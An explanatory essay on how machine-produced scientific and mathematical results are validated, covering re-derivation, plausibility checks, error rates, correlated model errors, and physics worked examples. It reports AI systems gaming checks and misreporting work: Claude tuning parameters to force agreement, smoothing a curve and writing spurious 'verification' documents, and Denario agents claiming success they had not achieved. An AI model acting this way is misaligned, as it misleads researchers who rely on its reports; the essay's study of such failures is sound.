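# Ways of validating machine results and the human skills each one requires

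## What it means to validate a machine result

A machine result is a claim, with its supporting material, that a computer system produced wholly or mainly by itself. The claim may be a formula, a theorem, the shape of a protein or the size of a drug's effect. The supporting material is whatever came with the claim, such as a proof, a data set or the code that analysed the data. Validating a machine result means finding out whether it is good enough to rely on for its intended use.

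Mathematicians have faced this task for half a century. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to work through more cases than any person could survey, and Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, recalls the long debate over whether this was a proof. Appel and Haken had at least devised the strategy themselves. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. The proof was found with the language model Claude and consists of a short note and some 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. Nobody will read that much Lean, so anyone who wants to rely on such a result has to check it some other way. The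 available methods differ a good deal in what they catch and in what the checker needs to know.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the builders followed the specification, from validation, which checks whether the product serves its purpose. In its guidance for systems engineers, NASA treats verification as evidence that a product meets every "shall" statement in the requirements document. Validation means trying the product in its intended surroundings, if possible with the people who will operate it. A system can meet its whole specification and still fail in use, typically because the specification left out something users needed.

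People who build simulations make the same distinction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes verification as checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation as checking whether they are the right equations for the system under study. A model can be numerically perfect and still omit an important process. Calibration is a separate activity, in which modellers adjust uncertain constants until the model fits some observations. Those observations cannot then validate the model, because the modeller has already adjusted it to fit them.

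Validation is always for a particular use and does not automatically carry over to another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary page, *validation*, that includes the ISO 9000 quality standard's definition, which ties the word to "a specific intended use or application". A second NIST glossary entry, *Validation*, gives a measurement example in which a laboratory with a working procedure for measuring nitrogen in water may also validate it for nitrogen in human serum.

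Other fields use these words more loosely than engineering does. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" for testing a hypothesis against theory or data, which an engineer would mostly call validation. Mathematicians speak of verifying a proof. From here on, "validation" means the whole task of finding out whether a result is good enough for its intended use, and "verification" means only a check against a specification.

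### Where a result can be wrong

Suppose that an AI agent (a language model that can run code and use other tools on its own) receives the records of a clinical trial. It reports that a drug lowers systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, by 8 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). There are four places where this report could be wrong:

- The execution: for one hospital, the agent's code subtracts the "before" and "after" readings in the wrong order.
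- The method: the agent compares patients who kept taking the drug with patients who gave it up, and the two groups differed in health to begin with.
- The question answered: 8 mmHg is the fall two hours after a dose, and the doctor wanted the average over a day.
- The evidence: the pressure cuffs in the clinic that treated most of the drug group read too low.

A careful reader of the code has a fair chance of finding the reversed subtraction, but could study it for a month without learning anything about the cuffs. The code might also reveal the faulty comparison, but this is less likely because the comparison assumes that patients who stop are like patients who continue, and the agent may never have written that assumption down. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) lists recovering unstated assumptions as one of the main tasks in checking a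 scientific paper, along with finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each and judging whether the method suits the question.

### Five modes of validation

A mode of validation is a kind of check, defined by what the checker compares the result with. There are five main modes, and the blood pressure claim shows how they differ.

Re-derivation compares the 8 mmHg result with a second answer to the same question. A statistician who has not seen the agent's code writes a new analysis of the same trial records and checks whether it also gives 8 mmHg. This will probably reveal a reversed subtraction, but it will not reveal a problem with the cuffs, because both analyses use the same readings.

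A plausibility check compares the figure with a known constraint, which every correct result must meet but some wrong results also meet. For example, the average fall among the treated patients cannot exceed the largest fall in any one of them, and the patients in the two groups must add up to the number in the trial. These checks take minutes and might well rule out a reported fall of 80 mmHg. A fall of 8 mmHg would pass, but so would 5 or 11, so passing does not show that the figure is correct.

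In an independent experiment, researchers test the claim against nature by giving the drug to new patients and measuring their blood pressure. If they use different cuffs from those used in the original study, this is the best way to expose faulty evidence, but it is also by far the slowest and most expensive check for this claim.

Statistical testing compares the figure with a probability model, usually one in which the drug does nothing. If individual changes in pressure have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg and each group has 50 patients, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of 15 × √(2/50) = 3 mmHg. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 8 mmHg or more, in either direction, in fewer than one trial in a hundred. With 10 patients in each group, the standard error is 6.7 mmHg and chance would produce such a gap in roughly one trial in four, so the same 8 mmHg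 result is much less trustworthy.

In formal proof, a program checks each step of an argument against the rules of logic and accepts or rejects it. This method hardly applies to clinical claims. Cornelio and colleagues note that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to start from, and that translating an informal problem into a formal statement can introduce errors. Clinical research relies on randomised trials and statistical inference instead. One could still prove part of a clinical claim, for example that the agent's code computes exactly the average that its specification describes. That would be verification in the engineers' sense, and *Towards Richer Challenge Problems for Scientific Computing Correctness* (2025) observes that researchers in formal methods have mostly worked on this kind of problem. If the specification is right, the proof would rule out the reversed subtraction,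 but it would not resolve any other doubts about the 8 mmHg figure.

Other validation methods also work poorly for some results. Testing a billion cases can disprove a claim about all whole numbers but cannot prove it. Plausibility checks work best in fields with strict laws, such as physics, and less well in biology, where theories are less formal and depend more on context.

### Miss rate and false alarm rate

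Any check can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of wrong results it accepts, and its false alarm rate is the share of right results it rejects. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that a single accuracy figure can hide both. When right answers are rare, a checker that rejects everything is nearly always correct but useless.

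What the user wants to know is how likely a result is to be right once it has passed. Write p for the chance that the result was right before the check, s for the pass rate of right results (one minus the false alarm rate) and m for the miss rate. Then

P(right, given a pass) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·m)

Suppose 60 per cent of a machine's results are right (p = 0.6), and a check passes 95 per cent of the right results (s = 0.95) and 30 per cent of the wrong ones (m = 0.3). Out of 1,000 results, the check passes 570 of the 600 right ones and 120 of the 400 wrong ones. Since 570 of the 690 results that pass are right, a pass raises the user's confidence from 60 to about 83 per cent, but about one in six of the results that pass is still wrong.

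The starting chance matters most of the three inputs. If only one result in ten was right to begin with, a result that passes the original check has a 0.26 chance of being right. Cutting the miss rate from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the chance from 0.826 to 0.93, while eliminating false alarms (s = 1) raises it only to 0.833. A second check helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses.

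Nie and colleagues measured both rates for language models that judge mathematical solutions, choosing weak models to imitate problems beyond a checker's ability. On research-level problems, with the false alarm rate held to 5 per cent, polling one model 16 times let through about 64 per cent of the wrong solutions. A two-step procedure, in which the model first lists possible errors and then examines each one, let through 42 per cent. If one candidate solution in ten were right, most of the solutions that passed either check would still be wrong. An expert would have to read about seven of them to find a right one after polling and about five after the two-step procedure, which is a useful reduction.

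These rates depend on both the check and the population of results it is applied to. A re-derivation that misses 10 per cent of coding slips may miss every case of bad data, so its overall miss rate depends on which errors the machine tends to make. For a new kind of machine result, nobody knows the mix of errors very well, and the p in the formula is often a guess too. What counts as "wrong" also depends on how the result will be used. Nie and colleagues separate errors that overturn a solution from minor ones, and remark that a slip that is forgivable in a proof sketch might cause a severe accident in production.

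### Generative expertise

The checks also require different skills. Generative expertise is the ability to produce the kind of result being checked, gained by doing such work. A statistician who has analysed many trials has it for the blood pressure claim. A cardiologist who has never analysed a trial has a general understanding of the domain instead, and knows what systolic pressure is, how much it varies over a day, and whether a fall of 8 mmHg matters to a patient. Someone may also know how to run a statistics package or a proof checker and read its output without having either generative expertise or an understanding of the domain.

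The three people would notice different things. The cardiologist is perhaps the likeliest to ask whether 8 mmHg is the fall after a dose or the average over a day. The statistician will want to know what became of the patients who stopped taking the drug. The person with the software can report that the calculation ran and what it gave. (Sociologists recognise a further kind, interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's talk and judgements without the ability to do its work.)

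Generative expertise takes a long time to acquire. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* says that doctoral students in mathematics spend years on the details of technical arguments before they can sense whether an approach is promising or leading them astray. The equivalent for laboratory scientists is the skill of getting a cell line to grow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says that catching a false claim in an agent's output can take a scientist with deep expertise, and warns that the same agents could de-skill new scientists before they develop that judgement.

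### Why checking has become the slow step

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000. Liu reports that about half were unverified at release. A day later the company withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. Fourteen more needed repairs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro session, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. They found that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

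A small number of withdrawals in the first days is weak evidence that the rest of the work is sound. Nie and colleagues ran their two-step checker, this time using a leading model, on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions held after revision, but OpenAI's own models had missed the mistakes, and finding them by hand might have taken specialists considerable effort.

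Ma argues that research got into this position because AI has removed most of the work of writing a paper but much less of the work of checking one, which each reader has to do afresh. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of labour, and this kept out a good deal of unreliable work before any referee saw it. The argument is about incentives more than a measurement, but a simple example illustrates it. If a result costs $500 to generate and $9,500 in expert time to check, making generation free lets the same budget cover only about 5 per cent more results. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI, concludes more generally that where checking costs much more than generating, the capacity to check sets the rate of discovery.

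In the laboratory sciences, validation is slow because experiments take time. Google DeepMind reports that its Co-Scientist agent took two days to propose five explanations for how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. The agent's first choice matched an unpublished finding that the microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out. Penadés could recognise the answer at once because his team had already done the work. Another laboratory with the same five explanations would have had to start experimenting, and an agent can't make cells grow faster. Google DeepMind sells AI and has an interest in saying that ideas are easy to produce, but its claim that experiments are slow is hardly controversial.

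Some results can be checked quickly. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture, an old and famous claim about when a polynomial map can be undone. The counterexample is an explicit formula in three variables, so checking it requires only calculation, and other researchers confirmed it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day. Most results are not in a form this easy to check. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release.

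## Re-derivation: reaching the result again by another route

An explicit counterexample takes one calculation to confirm. For most other machine results, the closest equivalent is to derive the answer again and see whether it matches. This can range from rerunning the same program to months of work by someone who has never seen the first attempt, and the effort spent largely determines which errors are found.

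### Four grades of re-derivation

The easiest grade is rerunning the same code on the same data. If the blood pressure agent's code gives 8 mmHg again, the code produced that figure, and no person or model typed it in afterwards. A rerun also exposes missing files and results that change with the computer's random numbers. It cannot expose the reversed subtraction, because the code repeats the mistake. Many researchers do no more than this. In the survey *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), about 53 per cent described checking AI-written code by running it to see whether it worked, and 7.5 per cent compared the output with an earlier result.

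In rewriting, the checker ignores the agent's code and writes new code from the agent's description of the analysis. This will probably expose the reversed subtraction and any step missing from the description. But if the described analysis compares patients who kept taking the drug with those who stopped, the new code will repeat that bad comparison.

A derivation by a different method can expose that kind of mistake. The statistician might compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the placebo, whether or not they kept taking it. The figure should drop somewhat, since the new average includes people who took very little of the drug, but a fall from 8 mmHg to 1 would be reason to re-examine the original comparison. The two methods rest on different assumptions, so a false assumption in one tends to make their results disagree.

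In an unseen derivation, another person or model receives the question and the data but not the first answer or its working. This is the best of the four at exposing a misread question, because the second analyst has to decide independently whether the doctor wants the fall after a dose or the average over a day. It also removes the temptation to keep adjusting an analysis until it gives the expected number. An unseen derivation can also use a different method, and the combination is stronger than either alone, though it still will not find the faulty pressure cuffs.

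A disagreement between two derivations does not show which one is wrong. A second analyst who gets one analysis in five wrong will dispute about a fifth of the correct results. Someone then has to trace each dispute to its source, which may take longer than the derivation did.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose that two checks each have a miss rate of m. If their misses are independent, both checks miss a wrong result with probability m². Otherwise the answer depends on r, the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always miss the same results:

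P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The added term is the covariance of two yes-or-no events that each have probability m.

In the earlier example, passing one check with a miss rate of 0.3 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 raised confidence in a result from 60 to about 83 per cent. If a second check has the same rates and its false alarms are independent of the first's, about 542 of the 600 right results in every 1,000 pass both checks. When r = 0, 36 of the 400 wrong results also pass both, so a result that passes both has about a 94 per cent chance of being right. When r = 0.5, 78 wrong results pass both and the chance is about 87 per cent, and when r = 1 the second check adds nothing.

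Correlation does proportionally more damage when the checks are good. With m = 0.01, two independent checks let through one in 10,000 wrong results. With a correlation of r = 0.5, they let through about one in 200, which is 50 times as many.

Re-derivation misses an error when the second derivation arrives at the same wrong answer as the first. Two unrelated slips will hardly ever produce the same wrong figure to two decimal places, so when two derivations agree on a wrong figure, their errors nearly always have a common cause. On a yes-or-no question, however, any two wrong answers agree. It is therefore worth asking the second analyst for a number or a formula, not just a verdict.

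### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. Some proponents also wanted to test software by treating an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. Both uses relied on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

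Twenty-seven students at two American universities wrote programs for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program. Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If the 27 programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

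About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when the computer rounds. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero degrees at one of the points but forgot about 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so common teaching can't be the whole explanation. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that testing may remove one-off mistakes first and leave the common ones. If so, the errors that survive in a well-tested program are the ones a second programmer is most likely to repeat.

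The experiment annoyed some proponents of N-version programming, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complaining that their work had been described inaccurately. They had concluded only that, for the one application they studied, using several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They did not conclude that using several versions is useless.

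Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the same specification, with 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial 200 tests. If the programs had failed independently, the researchers would have expected about 115 joint failures in a million tests, but they counted 429. The most common mistake was in computing the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. Using different agents did not reliably prevent shared failures. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 out of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

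Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting that program. This is useful when nobody knows in advance which program is bad, but voting did much less to prevent failures from the mistake that many programs shared.

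### How often language models share mistakes

Multiple-choice tests can measure shared errors directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the two models picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to pick the same wrong option, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both the deriving and the checking model with better ones may therefore leave fewer mistakes but a larger proportion in common.

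Polling more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but majority voting gives no way to identify which one.

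Choosing models that differ from each other does seem to help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to estimate how much structure the written answers of 38 models have in common. They measured shared errors on ten separate benchmarks, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different ones. These figures exclude agreement that arises because one wrong option attracts nearly every model. That kind of agreement can also mislead a user who relies on models agreeing, so the figures probably understate the risk.

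A multiple-choice test also contains a tempting wrong answer, which a calculation from scratch does not, so it would be a mistake to use 60 or 87 per cent as the value of r in the formula for physics or mathematics. Nobody has a good value of r for those subjects. The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes a sensible way to work without one. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not count their agreement as independent confirmation.

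### A physics calculation with Claude

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, supervised Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a complete research calculation. He describes the work in an article that Anthropic published. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations break down at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the aim was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose the problem partly because he was confident he could solve it himself. He used only text prompts and did not edit any files or paste in his own calculations.

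After three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations. Its theoretical curves matched a standard simulation, so two different methods appeared to agree. Schwartz read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors behind the mismatch. A match obtained that way is no evidence for the theory, since the same agent controlled both sides of the comparison. Later Claude produced a plot with a convincing uncertainty band, which looked much like the eventual correct plot. But Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty because the variations seemed too large, and had then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

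The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into separate pieces. It came at the start of the argument, and every later result depended on it. Claude had carried something over from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not notice the problem at first. He took hours to locate the error, but then two sentences of instruction were enough for Claude to derive the missing piece and correct the formula. Rerunning the code would not have exposed the error, nor would rewriting it from the draft, which contained the wrong formula.

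Schwartz also had to tell Claude which checks to apply. These were standard tests in the field, such as whether the answer stays the same under an arbitrary change of energy scale and whether it reduces to known results in simpler limits. Each test exposed further bugs. Claude could then carry out a named test in about five minutes, while a student who did not know how might need two weeks. Without this direction, Claude sometimes wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

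Schwartz then had Claude write out every calculation in detail and gave the write-up to OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign, but when he went through the work himself, he found a few places where all of them had missed terms. None of them could correctly apply a standard rule for removing infinities from the calculation, which left a stray log(4π) in the answer.

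This is one expert's account of one project, and the models it describes are a year old. Schwartz reported a few months later that the tools had steadily improved and that he was using language models in all of his research. The models of late 2026 can do far more without guidance. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids have a fatal flaw. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counts this as only the second solution of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A current model may not make the mistakes seen in Schwartz's project. It is less clear how much the checking of such work has changed. In October 2026 Idrissi still found that models could surround a single mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and that finding the mistake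 took expertise.

### Experts who rebuilt machine results

Re-derivation worked much more smoothly after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis said that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. An OpenAI model found an algorithm that takes only about 2^(K·n·log log n/√log n) steps, for some constant K. The fraction log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is.

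OpenAI published this with a Lean proof, and Anthropic soon released its own paper. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by the Wednesday of the same week. Refuting the hypothesis requires only that the fraction shrink to zero, at any rate, so they could give up the best possible running time for a shorter argument. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof that needs no outside results. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) reproduces their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches.

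Everyone involved knew the answer and the machine proofs were public, so these derivations were not blind, but they are still strong evidence. A mathematician who writes a new proof has to justify each step, and a short proof lets many other specialists do the same. Researchers have also begun to build on the result. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) works out which weaker hypothesis could replace ETH in showing that other problems are hard. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reworks the algorithm and estimates that methods of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so the result holds in theory but is no use for solving actual 3-SAT problems.

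Rewriting the code has also confirmed a data analysis. Denario is a system of AI agents that plans a study, analyses the data and writes the paper. In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) report that an expert on their team wrote new code to reproduce the figures in one of Denario's astrophysics papers, without access to the system's code. The expert obtained very similar correlations and reached the same conclusion. This makes a coding error in that paper unlikely, but it is little evidence that the data were good or the method well chosen. The check also came from the team that built Denario.

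The same team had a worse result with a paper on ring-shaped peptides (short chains of amino acids). Denario's agents repeatedly failed to solve the problem, then wrote a paper that reported success, with plots. The team could not find the solutions, and the code lacked the solver that the paper relied on. Even a rerun would probably have exposed this.

### What the checker has to know

Rerunning an analysis requires someone who can install software and follow instructions. Rewriting it requires a competent programmer who knows the field well enough to read a methods section and notice what is missing. Neither person needs to be able to devise the analysis themselves.

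Deriving a result by a different method requires generative expertise, because the person has to know that another route exists and be able to follow it to the end. Schwartz estimates that he could have done the whole C-parameter calculation without AI in three to five months. That ability let him recognise which part of the factorization formula needed a fresh derivation and suggest tests that Claude had not proposed.

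A user without this expertise can ask a second model for the other derivation. Disagreement between the two models is often informative, but deciding which one is right may still take an expert. If both models make the same mistake, the user gets no warning. Schwartz had to go through the calculation himself to find the terms that his three models had missed.

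## Dimensional analysis, limiting cases and symmetry

Some of the tests that Schwartz had to name for Claude were plausibility checks, which every correct formula must pass. A formula that fails one is therefore wrong, but passing is only evidence that it is correct. That evidence is stronger when few wrong formulas would pass. These checks usually take a few lines of algebra, and the checker does not need to know how the machine got its answer.

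### Units and the Buckingham pi theorem

Suppose that someone asks a machine how much speed a rocket gains by burning fuel in empty space. The correct answer is

Δv = u·ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the gain in speed, u is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's masses before and after the burn, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Dimensional analysis compares the units on the two sides of an equation. In the rocket equation, Δv = u·ln(m₀/m₁), both sides are in metres per second, because u is a speed and the mass ratio m₀/m₁ is a pure number, as is its logarithm. If the machine had written u·ln(m₀)/m₁, the right side would be in metres per second per kilogram, which cannot be a speed. The logarithm of a mass is also a sign of error, because its value depends on whether the mass is in kilograms or pounds.

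In general, by the Buckingham pi theorem, one can rewrite a physically meaningful equation in n variables using only n − k dimensionless combinations of those variables, where k is the number of independent dimensions among them. (Formally, k is the rank of the matrix that lists the power of each basic dimension in each variable.) The rocket equation has four variables. They involve mass, length and time, but length and time occur only together, as a speed, so k is 2 and there are two dimensionless combinations, Δv/u and m₀/m₁. Any correct formula in these four variables must therefore have the form Δv = u·f(m₀/m₁) for some function f.

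The theorem does not restrict f. A machine that omitted the logarithm and wrote u·m₀/m₁ would pass a check of units, and so would one that wrote 2u·ln(m₀/m₁). The stray log(4π) in Schwartz's calculation was also a pure number, so checking units could not have caught it.

Dimensional analysis also cannot show that the list of variables is wrong. A rocket that climbs straight up from the ground loses roughly g·t of speed to gravity during a burn of t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 1 km/s for a 100-second burn. Someone who leaves g and t off the list will get a formula that ignores this loss, even though its units are correct.

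An order-of-magnitude estimate can catch some errors that a unit check misses. Chemical rockets have exhaust speeds of around 3 km/s, and even a rocket that burned 99.9 per cent of its mass would gain only about seven times its exhaust speed. If a program reports a gain of 7,000 km/s, it has probably confused metres with kilometres. A factor-of-two error would be much harder to notice this way.

### Limiting cases

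To test a limiting case, the checker sets a variable to an extreme where the answer is already known. A rocket that burns no fuel gains no speed, so Δv must be zero when m₀ = m₁. The formula without the logarithm fails this test because it gives u, but the formula with the extra factor of two gives zero and passes.

Checking how the formula approaches its limit is more demanding. By conservation of momentum, burning fuel equal to 1 per cent of the rocket's mass should add very nearly 1 per cent of the exhaust speed. The doubled formula gives 2 per cent and fails. But the wrong formula u·(m₀/m₁ − 1) passes this test and the previous one. The checker could catch it by dividing the burn into two stages that each halve the mass, because the two gains in speed should add up to the gain for the whole burn. The wrong formula gives u for each stage but 3u for the whole burn, while the correct one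 gives about 0.69u for each stage and 1.39u in total.

In a symmetry check, the checker makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as rotating the apparatus or relabelling identical particles, and sees whether the formula gives the same value. Limits and symmetries were the main plausibility checks on one of the best-known physics formulas proposed by a language model.

### The gluon formula that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured

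Gluons are particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate the probability that particles interact in a particular way. The simplest approximation, called "tree level", leaves out quantum loops. Each gluon has one of two possible spin orientations, called positive and negative helicity. Textbook arguments suggested that the tree-level amplitude is always zero when one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) showed in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that these arguments fail when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

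According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the human authors first worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. The six-gluon formula has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro found much shorter forms for the case in which one gluon decays into all the others, and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then arrived at the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

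The amplitudes for three and four gluons are short enough to check here. Each gluon i has a vector with two components, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the vectors sum to zero because momentum is conserved. Write sgᵢⱼ for the sign, +1 or −1, of the cross product xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ. Swapping i and j reverses the sign. After removing some standard factors, the authors' hand calculation gives

A₁₂₃ = sg₁₂

A₁₂₃₄ = ½(sg₂₃·sg₄₁ + sg₁₂·sg₃₄)

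The known limit comes from a theorem by the physicist Steven Weinberg. *Gravitational scattering amplitudes in collinear and high-energy limits* (2026) explains that when one gluon's momentum goes to zero (the gluon becomes "soft"), the amplitude becomes a universal factor multiplied by the amplitude without that gluon. For gluon 4, the factor is ½(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁).

To test the four-gluon formula, let vector 4 shrink to zero. The other three vectors must then sum to zero, so vector 3 is minus the sum of vectors 1 and 2. The cross product of 2 with 3 is therefore minus the cross product of 2 with 1, since the cross product of 2 with itself vanishes. This equals the cross product of 1 with 2, so sg₂₃ becomes sg₁₂, and

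A₁₂₃₄ → ½(sg₁₂·sg₄₁ + sg₁₂·sg₃₄) = ½(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)·A₁₂₃

The formula passes.

### Planting errors in the formula

One way to judge a check is to introduce errors deliberately and see which ones it catches. Suppose we reverse the sign of the first term in A₁₂₃₄. The limit becomes ½(sg₃₄ − sg₄₁)·A₁₂₃, which is never right. For example, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1.01, −0.99) and (0.01, −0.01), all four signs in the formula are +1. The soft theorem requires an amplitude of 1, but the faulty formula gives 0.

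Now suppose the machine has added a spurious term, c·(sg₁₂ − sg₂₃), where c is any number. As vector 4 shrinks, the two signs become equal and the term vanishes, so the faulty formula passes this limit. A symmetry check catches the error, because these amplitudes depend on the order of the gluons around a circle and it should make no difference which one is listed first. Take the vectors (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3), for which sg₁₂ is −1 and the other three signs are +1. The spurious term is −2c starting from gluon 1, but starting from gluon 2 it is c·(sg₂₃ − sg₃₄), which is zero. The correct formula gives the same value from either starting point.

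Shrinking vector 1 instead of vector 4 would also have exposed the spurious term. A formula that uses only the signs sg₁₂, sg₂₃, sg₃₄ and sg₄₁ must be correct if it satisfies the soft theorem for all four gluons, provided that the three-gluon amplitude is correct. Because the vectors sum to zero, at least one neighbouring pair of signs around the circle must agree. Every such pattern also occurs when one of the vectors is close to zero, where the theorem fixes the amplitude.

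That proviso matters because if the machine had doubled every amplitude, whatever the number of gluons, both sides of the soft theorem would double and the error would pass. It would pass the cyclic symmetry check for the same reason. Only comparison with an independently known value, such as A₁₂₃, could expose it.

Necessary conditions can also be jointly sufficient for larger numbers of gluons. Guevara (2026), in *Gluons and Knots*, treats the vectors as the sides of a closed polygon. The amplitude stays constant as the polygon changes shape, except at certain degenerate shapes, where it may jump. Guevara proves that three rules for those jumps, together with the soft theorem, a reflection rule and the correct value for a triangle, determine the amplitude for every generic polygon. *Can Locality, Unitarity, and Hidden Zeros Completely Determine Tree-Level Amplitudes?* (2026) cites earlier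 work showing that the soft theorem and its first correction are enough to determine the wider family of tree-level gluon amplitudes. Once someone has established that such a list of conditions is complete, a formula that meets all of them is proved correct, not just plausible.

### Which checks the authors applied to which formula

The four-gluon formula above came from the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. GPT-5.2 Pro's formula covers only the decay of one gluon into the others. It is a product with two fewer factors than there are gluons, and each factor is half the sum of two signs. For four gluons it reads

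½(sg₁₂ + sg₂₃) · ½(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)

Guevara and colleagues report five consistency checks, which bear on the two formulas in different ways:

| Condition | What it requires | General solution of the recursion | GPT-5.2 Pro's decay formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic symmetry | The choice of first gluon makes no difference | Holds | Extends the formula to decays of the other gluons |
| Reflection | Reversing the order changes the sign if the number of gluons is odd, and otherwise changes nothing | Holds | Holds |
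| U(1) decoupling | The amplitudes for every position of one gluon among the rest add up to zero | Holds | Holds |
| Kleiss–Kuijf relations | Further sums link amplitudes with different orders | Holds | Holds |
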